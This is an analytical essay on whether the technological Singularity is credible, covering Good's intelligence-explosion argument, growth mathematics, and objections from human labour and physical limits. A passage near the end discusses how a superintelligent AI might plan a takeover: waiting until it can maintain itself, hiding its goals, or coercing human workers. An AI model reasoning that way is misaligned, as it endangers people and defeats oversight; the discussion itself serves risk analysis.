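# Is the Singularity a credible forecast? Human labour, physical limits and the case against fast takeoff

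## What the Singularity forecast claims

The Singularity is a predicted break in human history that would be caused by machine intelligence improving itself at an accelerating rate. In the usual version, engineers build a computer system about as capable as a person. That system helps to design a better one, which designs a better one still, and before long machines are as far beyond people in ability as people are beyond mice. The idea is nearly seventy years old, and mathematicians, novelists, inventors and philosophers have described it differently. The disagreement over its credibility arises partly because people use the same word for several forecasts.

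### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary, although later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

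The forecast's claim about machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and added that people would then no longer need to work. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would follow.

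Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there. He also described how the forecast might fail. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware progress would level off and the runaway would never start.

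In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times faster, which is how he arrived at some 20,000 years' worth of progress (at the 2001 rate) in the twenty-first century. His Singularity is the nearly vertical part of this growth curve, during which people merge with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his well-known predictions of AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

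Academic philosophers mostly left the subject alone until Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out as premises and a conclusion. He distinguished a loose sense of the word (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a very strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense between them, which is Good's mechanism. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, had already counted nine meanings in use. Most fall into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. These are roughly Kurzweil's, Vinge's and Good's versions, respectively, and evidence against one may not refute another. If computer chips stopped improving, for example, that would seriously weaken Kurzweil's extrapolation but do less damage to Good's argument, because Good did not extrapolate a trend.

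### Good's argument, step by step

Written out in full, with the parts Good left unsaid, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design a better machine than people can.
4. *Unstated:* design ability rises with intelligence, so the better machine is also a better designer.
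5. *Unstated:* better designs do not become too hard to find as the easy ones are used up.
6. *Unstated:* no other input runs short.
7. So each machine designs a better successor, again and again, and intelligence explodes.

Even the repetition in the last line is only implicit in the original, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes.

Step 3 is open to question because Good compared his machine with a single clever person, while teams and whole industries design real computers. A machine could beat any one engineer and still fall short of the industry. The natural reply is that software is easy to copy, so the first such machine need not work alone. In Sandberg's survey of growth models, extremely rapid growth becomes likely if mental capital can be copied, which supports this reply.

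Premise 4, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. He supports it with the example of Alan Turing, whose design capacity was only modestly greater than an average person's but led to enormously different results (a computer, as against nothing of importance). He also describes a case against it, in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Gains that halve in this way continue indefinitely but never raise intelligence more than about 21 per cent above where it started. The Turing example is weakened by the fact that he worked when the field was almost empty. It suggests that better minds make better designers, but it is very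 little evidence for premise 5, which concerns the supply of designs still to be found. Premise 5 is the chief target of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the fullest recent philosophical attack on the forecast.

For premise 6, the inputs that might run short include chips, electricity, data, time for experiments and human labour. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature slow down or stop because they lack some resource. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. He may well be right about energy, but that doesn't settle whether the other inputs will run short.

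### What kind of growth

The seven lines of Good's argument contain no durations, so the argument could be sound even if the explosion took three hundred years. A forecast must also specify what grows, how fast, and with what result. Thorstad builds on *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection by Eden, Moor and colleagues, and takes every singularity hypothesis to have three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will produce a break in history.

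For Good, the quantity is intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure on a single scale. Recent economic models often use algorithmic efficiency instead, which researchers can at least estimate. It means how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. Ord says that such a model therefore describes an explosion of efficiency, or of cheap machine labour, rather than strictly one of intelligence.

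The growth claim needs a little mathematics. Let *A* be the quantity, and suppose its rate of increase depends on its present level:

rate of increase of *A* = *k* × *A*ᵖ

where *k* is a constant. If the exponent *p* equals 1, growth is exponential: *A* doubles again and again at equal intervals. If *p* is below 1, growth is slower than that. If *p* is above 1, every doubling takes less time than the last and the curve heads for infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Take *p* = 2, with *k* and the starting level both 1. Then *A* has doubled by time 0.5, reached ten by time 0.9 and a thousand by time 0.999, and at time 1 the formula breaks down.

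The difference matters because exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Curves of this second type have misled people before. A well-known 1960 model closely fitted past world population and implied that the population would be infinite by 2026.

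The forecast does not fail simply because nothing real becomes infinite. Sandberg complains that the name itself has encouraged people to think it does, and Ord doubts that anyone who works on such models expects a literal infinity. They expect the formula to stop fitting before the date when it would give an infinite value, as the exponential formula for bacteria in a dish stops fitting when the dish fills up. Kurzweil, too, says that growth rates stay finite. The open question is how far *A* rises before the formula stops fitting.

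In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a simple model of how progress could become so fast, in which computers take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the computers then do the research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This result depends on the time for one full turn of the improvement loop, which Ord calls the generation time, falling towards zero. If it cannot fall below some minimum, for example because a chip factory takes a certain time to build, progress may still be extremely fast, but speed would not become infinite in a finite time.

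### Four claims under one name

People arguing about the Singularity most often switch from one claim to another when they discuss the third component, the break in history. They make at least four different claims about it.

The weakest claim is that AI helps to build AI. Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense that Ord adopts, means that AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then contribute more, though people may still do nearly all the work and the gains may fade. In this sense it is already happening. AI has found better methods for training neural networks and faster ways to multiply matrices, and it helps to write the code for new AI systems. That alone does not imply much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement somewhere.

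A second claim is that AI will take over AI research entirely. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish whether AI research can be automated from whether it actually is. Research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, but a company or regulator might still keep people in the work.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used for training). This is the claim that would justify talk of a runaway, and full automation does not guarantee it. A laboratory staffed wholly by machines slows down if good ideas become scarce faster than the machines improve. Full automation is not strictly required either, because the definition holds the human workforce constant, not at zero. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that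 today's feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for the literal infinity, while Ord and Chalmers use it more loosely. A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days, months or about a year. Bostrom's definition is stricter. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years.

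The last claim is that the world changes at once. Suppose AI becomes very good at work a computer can check automatically, such as making training code run faster, but improves much less at running a hospital or settling a border dispute. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad, and show that the improvement loop needs only the narrow kind. AI research could therefore accelerate while the economy carried on much as before. Chalmers had similarly argued in 2010 that a self-improving ability matters to the rest of us only to the extent that other abilities improve with it. He suspected that enough of them would, but called the extent an open question.

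### Elasticity, complements and diminishing returns

Whether automated research leads to self-sustaining acceleration is at bottom an economic question, and three ideas from economics recur throughout the debate.

*Elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If a gardener waters 1 per cent more and picks 0.4 per cent more tomatoes, the elasticity of tomatoes with respect to water is 0.4. In a chain of causes, elasticities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms 1 per cent better make AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that AI 1 per cent more capable raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.5 per cent. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Good algorithms also help researchers directly to find the next ones, with an elasticity of, say, 0.5. The total is 0.9, which is the exponent *p* from the growth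 formula, and because it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If AI becomes somewhat more useful in research, so that the 0.5 in the loop rises to 0.7, the total becomes 1.06 and the growth rate rises over time, even with no new staff or computers. A moderate change in one number can reverse the forecast, so rough estimates of these numbers give limited support to either side.

*Complements* are inputs that need each other, as a bicycle needs both a frame and wheels. A workshop with a thousand wheels and ten frames can make only ten bicycles, and more wheels would not help, even if they were free. *Substitutes* can replace each other, as margarine can replace butter in a cake. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. A bottleneck is an input that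 output depends on and that other inputs cannot replace, however plentiful they are. If machine thinking is a complement to human judgement in AI research, or to computing power for experiments, then a shortage of that other input limits research even when machine thinking is abundant.

*Diminishing returns* set in when each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, within minutes, and the deeper, warier ones that remain take days. Many social scientists think research works this way beyond a certain point. The forecast can still hold if researchers improve faster than research gets harder, and premise 5 in Good's argument in effect assumes that they will.

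### Speed, ceiling and date

A forecast of the Singularity combines three predictions: when machines will reach human level, how quickly they will improve after that, and how far they will get before progress flattens. Any one of these could be right while the others are wrong. AI research might speed up tenfold in a month and then stall, or it might advance for two centuries until machines are incomparably more capable than us. Chalmers argued for a high ceiling but committed himself to very little on timing or speed. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step beyond it, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. A person can accept all of these claims and still think a fast takeoff absurd.

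The main objections challenge different parts of the forecast. Diminishing returns would slow progress and, if severe enough, also produce a kind of ceiling, as in the sequence that never gets past 21 per cent. Bottlenecks, shortages of computing power, and the time that experiments and factories take would also slow progress, and they count against the claim that the world changes at once. The physical limits of computing would set a ceiling, but they matter to the forecast only if they lie close above human ability, and Chalmers thought it unlikely that the brain is anywhere near them. The poor record of past predictions mainly casts doubt on the date. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, but his error about the date doesn't affect the strength of his seven steps. Older objections, from philosophers such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus,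 deny premise 1 or deny that such a machine would really think. Chalmers sets the second objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that only behaves superintelligently would change the world just as much.

The objection from human labour is harder to match to a premise. Its proponents point out that no technology has ever advanced, or even kept running, without people, and conclude that Good assumed what he needed to show when he wrote that people would no longer have to work. This objection challenges premise 6 by treating labour as the input that runs short. But self-sustaining acceleration is compatible with a constant human workforce, so continued dependence on people is not enough to show that AI progress will be slower than forecast. Proponents also have to show that human labour is a complement which machines cannot replace, and that too little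 of it is available for the pace the forecast requires.

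## The argument that technology needs human labour

Proponents of the objection from human labour rarely write it out as a formal argument. In its strongest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every working technology rests on human upkeep, production, know-how and judgement.
2. Self-improving machines would need all four for as long as they kept improving.
3. Machines cannot supply all four themselves in time.
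4. So AI progress keeps to the pace of human work, and there is no runaway.

A data centre illustrates premise 1. Technicians replace its failed power supplies (upkeep), and miners, chemical workers and chip-factory engineers make what is inside it (production). Know-how is harder to see because much of it is tacit, meaning that workers have never written it down. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes the building of a software company, Scalyr, where finding faults took years of general debugging experience and further years with that one system. When the largest customer left, the team talked for months before deciding that its real advantage was something it had treated as a minor detail. Judgement means choosing what to aim for and noticing when a result is bad. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, grants that language models now generate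 training data, debug code and rank outputs for their successors, but points out that people still select the objectives and curate the data.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 as a description of the present. Premise 2 fits slow forecasts better than fast ones. An acceleration lasting twenty years would wear out several generations of chips, so it would need mines and factories throughout. A takeoff lasting eight months could run largely on chips that an AI company had already installed. It would still need people to keep the data centre running, and whatever know-how and judgement the research required, but it could do without a new mine. Most of the dispute therefore concerns premise 3, especially the words "in time".

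### Dependence now, during a takeoff, or for ever

The claim that machines need people may mean that machines depend on human labour now, that they will still depend on it during the years in which forecasters expect a takeoff, or that they must always depend on it. These claims require very different evidence.

A forecaster might expect machines to take over AI research in 2030 and a fast takeoff to follow in 2031. Proof that AI laboratories depend on their staff in 2026 does not contradict this forecast, because the forecaster believes it too. A critic would have to argue that the laboratories will still depend on their staff in 2031, either because they always will or because the handover will take longer than the forecaster expects.

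Even then, the remaining human work has to be slow or scarce enough to matter. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the research at their old pace while machines do the rest almost instantly. The same staff then gets through the work nearly ten times faster, which fits a decade of progress into about a year. (Economists' weak-link models deal with how far such leftover tasks hold back everything else.)

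To show that technology will always need human labour, critics would have to explain why no machine could ever do some job that a human body and brain can do. They more often point to history, in which no technology has run for long without people. Their opponents call this inferring "never" from "not yet". Pickering's essay is open to this objection. Its evidence describes how companies build AI today, which supports its caution about assuming that the process will become autonomous, but not the claim in its subtitle, "Why AI Can't Build Itself". The historical record deserves some weight because it covers thousands of years and every industry, but the machines in it could not read a manual or diagnose a fault, and the dispute is about machines that can. Even if machines could eventually do without human labour, it does not follow that they will do so soon.

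The claim about the takeoff years is easier to defend. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra published in Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a mechanism for it. He expects AI systems to learn to handle unusual cases without engineers always having to program for them by hand, but he thinks this learning will often have to happen inside organisations doing real work. That takes time, because data accumulate slowly and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still makes mistakes. The argument is convincing for hospitals or travel booking, but weaker for AI research, where the AI company would be testing the system on its own work and has a strong incentive to do so.

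A critic of fast takeoff can accept that self-improvement is happening. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects superhuman coding assistants to help bring a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that this will not lead to a fast takeoff.

### Thinking and doing

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the best-known version of this objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He used "thinkism" to mean the mistaken idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was criticising a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins in a few more hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and has the beginnings of nanotechnology two days later. Kelly accepted that machines smarter than people are probably possible, perhaps well before 2045, but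 he expected "not much" to happen the day after one appeared.

His reason is that science needs facts that nobody can get by thinking. Reading can't reveal how a cell ages if no one has done the right experiments, and those experiments can go only as fast as cells grow. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly (2017) adds in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a simulation can run faster than the process it models only by leaving something out, so somebody must still check it against the real process, which can't be sped up.

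Protein research has since given some support to each side. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement, and it took hours or less where laboratory work had often taken months. Its speed and accuracy made the scenario Kelly mocked more plausible. But AlphaFold 2 was trained on well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratory workers had determined over about half a century, so it depended on the kind of data he meant.

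The thinkism objection is strong in medicine but weak in mathematics, where thinking alone can produce results. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's review of her own forecasts, counts more than a dozen open questions that AI agents settled within a couple of months, with formal proof checkers confirming the answers. AI research lies somewhere between the two, because its experiments run on computers and so aren't limited by how fast cells divide, but they still take time and chips.

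Kelly's argument is also not really about labour, because a robot technician would wait just as long as a human one for a culture to grow. If he is right, even a world that had automated every job could not cure ageing in a week. AI software, however, might still improve very fast even if machines never replaced any technicians. Thinkism is therefore a good objection to the claim that the whole world changes at once, but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory.

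### Intelligence as the work of a civilisation

Kelly's critics could answer that a clever enough machine would at least be good at making cleverer machines. François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer, argue that a single mind could not do even that, because single minds have never done much alone.

*Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary of his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Chollet argues that intelligence is always fitted to a situation. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. In his view, the bottleneck is currently the environment rather than the brain, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little.

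Chiang reached a similar view by a different argument. *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), his essay for *The New Yorker*, begins with St Anselm's proof that God exists. Roughly, Anselm argued that God is the greatest being imaginable and that a God who didn't exist would be less great. Critics reply that nobody can define a being into existence, and Chiang suspects Good of trying to do the same with the ultraintelligent machine. The comparison is a little unfair, because Good uses his definition only to argue that such a machine could design a better one. That people can build the first machine is a separate, factual premise.

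Chiang's stronger example is the compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. If a programmer writes a compiler that produces fast code and runs it on its own source code, the result is a faster version of the same compiler. Running the new version on the same source code produces only an identical copy. The improvement stops after one round because the compiler adds no ideas to those the programmer put into it. Chiang concludes that recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole", as people invent tools such as better notation and pass them on. Even *Until Its Time Comes*, a rebuttal of Chiang's essay, mostly accepts this point.

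Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders an almost supernatural ability to reshape their environment. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The reply works because chimpanzees and early humans began in much the same environment but only humans built a civilisation, so the brain must explain part of the difference. It does not show that a further increase in intelligence would have an equally large effect.

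A new model does not start as a castaway would, because AI companies train it on writing that contains much of what civilisation knows. If progress comes from many minds sharing what they find, as Chiang argues, then a few million machine researchers who read each other's results would probably speed it up. Unlike the compiler, which cannot search for new ideas, AI systems already find some.

The argument from civilisation is therefore effective against the old picture of a lone genius in a box, but much less so against an automated industry. Its point about tacit knowledge still holds, because knowledge that nobody wrote down is not in the training data, and machines would have to acquire it by practice or from people. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, argues that believers in a runaway have to assume this problem does not arise, and that the machine can redesign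 itself and carry on at electronic speed without spending years relearning everything or having long conversations with human tutors.

### Workers out of sight

Other critics look at who does the work inside systems that companies sell as automatic. For *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri studied people in the United States and India who are paid by the piece through online platforms to label images, check flagged posts and correct software's mistakes. They describe a paradox of automation's "last mile", in which automating one task creates new ones at the edge of what machines can do, and companies hire people for those. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) also covers work in lithium mines and warehouses.

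Matteo Pasquinelli gives the theory behind this argument in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). Charles Babbage modelled his nineteenth-century mechanical calculating engines on the way human calculators had already divided up their work. Pasquinelli argues that AI also copies the organisation of collective labour, not the workings of a brain. On this theory, a machine embodies past human work, so a machine that improved without people would be a contradiction, or at least hard to explain.

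Pasquinelli's account is persuasive as history, but the origin of a machine's design does not settle what the machine will need next. The account may even help the other side. If machines take over jobs once people have divided them into clear steps, the more routine parts of AI research are obvious candidates for automation.

Gray and Suri's paradox is harder to answer, because it is a claim about what happens after each round of automation. But it implies only that some human tasks will remain. It doesn't establish how much work they will involve or whether they will limit how fast technology advances. They may not, since a company that needs another ten thousand people to label images can usually find them within weeks.

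In some areas the hidden work is also shrinking. AI companies used to rely heavily on human raters to judge a model's answers. For mathematics and programming they now often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. People still devise many of the problems and write many of the checks, but nobody has to grade each answer. These books' findings about pay and recognition matter whether or not a takeoff happens.

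### What the "self" includes

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) starts from that same training method and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. An improvement loop needs a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones. Something has to generate that signal, and something has to change it once it stops being useful. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every such loop as a bet that some signal can stand in for human judgement. This works where a program can check the answer, but elsewhere a group of agents that are all copies of one model may just amplify that model's habits.

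Salvaggio cites as evidence an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without showing them the papers. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed.

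The comparison with the loudspeaker holds only for a closed loop, where the microphone howls because nothing new reaches it. An agent that runs real experiments learns something from outside itself each time, and Salvaggio accepts that supplying enough variety is not impossible. The experiment under discussion is strong evidence that research needs people now. It is weaker evidence that research will still need them over the next few years, because the skill that AI lacks is hard for a program to check and therefore hard for companies to train.

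Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has tried to automate his own safety projects, came to a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. He found that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle and thought it was improving much more slowly than other abilities. He estimated that, at the current rate, AI would need at least several more years to match the best experts' research taste. But he also thought much of today's progress comes from fairly unexciting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed research up a great deal.

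Salvaggio's question has more than one reasonable answer, depending on what counts as the "self". The model alone does not improve itself today, since people choose its goals and much of its training material. An AI company, including its staff, chips and models, clearly does improve itself, though we don't yet know how quickly.

### What happens if the people leave

Cotra takes an intelligence explosion seriously, but she makes the case for human labour more starkly than most critics do. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she observes that removing the people from any major sector of the economy would cut its output by 100 per cent, and that this has always been true. Farmers have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, for example, but if nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would sit idle and we would starve,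 just as our ancestors would have.

Cotra guesses that removing the machines instead, so that farmers had to work like medieval peasants, would cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines are complements. A loss of 100 per cent without people therefore shows that a sector needs people, but not how many. In 1900 around two in five American workers worked on farms. Now fewer than one in fifty do, and they grow much more food.

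Cotra divides the shift from total dependence on human labour to total independence into three stages. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches *parity* when machines alone would produce more than people alone, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output.

A farm example with invented figures shows how the stages differ. The farm grows 100 tonnes of grain with people and machines together, and 5 tonnes with people alone. Only the machines' ability to work alone changes from row to row.

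| Stage | Machines alone | Loss if the people go | Loss if the machines go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | 100% | 95% |
| Adequacy | 1 tonne | 99% | 95% |
| Parity | 6 tonnes | 94% | 95% |
| Nearly full automation | 80 tonnes | 20% | 95% |
| Supremacy | 104 tonnes | none (a gain of 4%) | 95% |

Reaching adequacy breaks the historical rule but changes almost nothing else. A critic who had said "never" would be wrong, but everyone who relied on the farm would still go hungry. Parity is a lower bar here than it sounds, because people without machines grow so little that 6 tonnes passes it.

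Parity would mean much more in AI research. If AI tools only doubled the pace of research, people without them would still manage half the doubled pace, and machines alone would have to beat that to reach parity. This is why Cotra can describe her older threshold for full automation of AI research, a slowdown of less than 25 per cent if the leading company fired its technical staff, as only somewhat beyond parity. On the imaginary farm, full automation would be far beyond parity.

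In chess, computers playing alone now beat teams of a person and a computer, and the human partner can do no better than defer to the machine on every move. But no sector of the economy has rules as exact and results as undisputed as those of chess.

Distinguishing these stages clarifies the disagreement over whether technology needs human labour. Someone who believes the dependence is permanent predicts that some essential sector will never reach adequacy. Someone who believes it will last through the takeoff years predicts that the loss from removing people will stay large past a certain date, but may accept that every essential sector will eventually reach adequacy. Both predictions could be proved false, unlike the vaguer claim that technology needs people.

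The loss is hard to measure, since no company will dismiss its researchers to find out. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research to pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to machines that could only just do it. She thinks agents left to themselves today would get hopelessly stuck within weeks, but she is not certain. Trials on single projects, like the one with the unpublished conference papers, are probably the closest thing to a test, but they can miss failures that only build up over months.

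### Forecasts for the stages

Cotra applies the stages to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production includes chips, chip factories and the machines inside them, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. For research, she expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, because at parity a company would in effect have millions of researchers instead of the thousands it has now.

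In a post written in the spring of 2026, Greenblatt compares Cotra's median dates with his own, a median being the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For parity in research, Cotra's median is early 2030 and his is early 2031. For parity in production, hers is mid-2032 and his is late 2034. Their tests differ slightly, since he compares firing the people with going back to the AI of 2020, and his production milestone also covers the ability to win wars. He gives a 30 per cent chance of research parity by the end of 2028, and perhaps a 26 per cent chance of a stricter stage by then, at which firing everyone would slow research by only about 5 per cent.

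The gap of nearly four years between these dates overstates the wait Greenblatt expects between the two kinds of parity. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up over successive steps, which pushes the later median date back by more than the typical wait. The medians for another pair of his milestones are about three and a half years apart, while his median for the wait itself is about 1.75 years.

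Other forecasters use similar tests. The AI Futures Project, for instance, defines an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading company would keep for coding if it had to choose between the AI and its human software engineers. This definition covers parity with humans in one occupation and doesn't specify who decides what code to write.

All of these dates are personal judgements, and Greenblatt says that his own shift from week to week. Cotra's January forecasts for 2026 can be partly checked. By mid-August, AI had reached the tasks she had named about 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead in mathematics, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for a hundred guests. She did not make her larger forecasts earlier to match, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

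Most human labour is more like the wedding than the mathematics, and production parity would require machines to master a great deal of such work, as well as mining and building. Cotra expects automated research to produce AI that can learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, after which the main task would be to manufacture enough robots. Her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is about full independence, meaning self-sufficient AI that could outlast humanity. There she also raises a halfway case, in which people still do the physical work but need little expertise, because the AI has the knowledge and directs them. Removing those people would still cut output by 100 per cent, but the know-how and judgement in premise 1 would no longer have to come from humans.

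## Whether machines could maintain and reproduce themselves

An AI that guides a human technician through an earpiece still depends on that technician. In a January 2026 post, Cotra describes a later stage, which she calls self-sufficient AI, when no humans are needed. She defines it as AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. If every human suddenly died, these systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. Without human help, every sector that AI depends on would have to produce more than enough to replace what wears out.

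The definition covers what companies have installed as well as what AI could do. An AI that knows how to run a power station does not count as self-sufficient while people still do the repairs and no robots are there to take over. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years.

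### The chain that has to close

Electricity is the most urgent need. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI in 2023, Lee wrote that large staffs constantly fix the power and internet services that consumers think of as automatic. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he argued, the internet would soon stop, along with any AI that depended on it. He knew of few if any robots agile enough to mend an overhead power line, repair an underground cable or replace a failing server, and people also repair the robots when they break.

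Chips wear out more slowly, lasting about five to seven years according to a post by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. If each chip lasts six years, an operator with 600,000 has to replace about 100,000 a year to keep the same number running. Making them takes silicon wafers, lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light) and factories. Cotra traces the supply chain back to the few mines that yield pure enough quartz. Robots would have to do every job in that chain and also make more robots. If there were a single job they could not do, such as polishing the mirrors for lithography machines, chip production would end when the existing machines wore out.

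An AI population could grow for a while without any of this, by making its software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out eventually. Over the longer term the machines would also have to find new materials and energy sources and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

Heninger cites machines' dependence on people as an argument against a well-known scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone on Earth in the same second. An AI that did so today would destroy itself, because it would kill the people who run its power stations and make its chips. He considers three ways the AI might avoid this. It might work out how to do everything itself, but without practice it would be staking its future on untested skills. It might practise first, but people would find it much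 easier to notice an AI making semiconductors than an AI lying about its goals. It might persuade or enslave the workers it needs, but there are a great many of them, spread over the world. One reader objected, fairly, that Heninger lists obstacles without asking how an AI would try to get round them. His argument gives an AI with long-term goals a good reason to wait, but only until machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people, and it does not apply to a takeover that leaves people alive and working.

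### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In Asterisk, Lee put the chance of it happening within twenty years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee argues mainly from his experience reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship ran wheeled robots that delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though, as far as he could tell, they needed no hardware breakthrough. Repairs, thin profits and the need for human supervision may all have slowed their spread. He expects humanoid robots to face similar problems on a larger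 scale, and estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to get from a fully capable prototype to the hundred million or billion affordable machines that would replace human workers.

Cotra's forecast assumes help that Starship's developers did not have. She expects AI to become far more intelligent while companies automate physical work alongside software. She also thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, a better model could very quickly make robots already in factories much more useful. If hardware is the main limit, each improvement will take longer because companies will have to develop and manufacture new parts.

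### Hands

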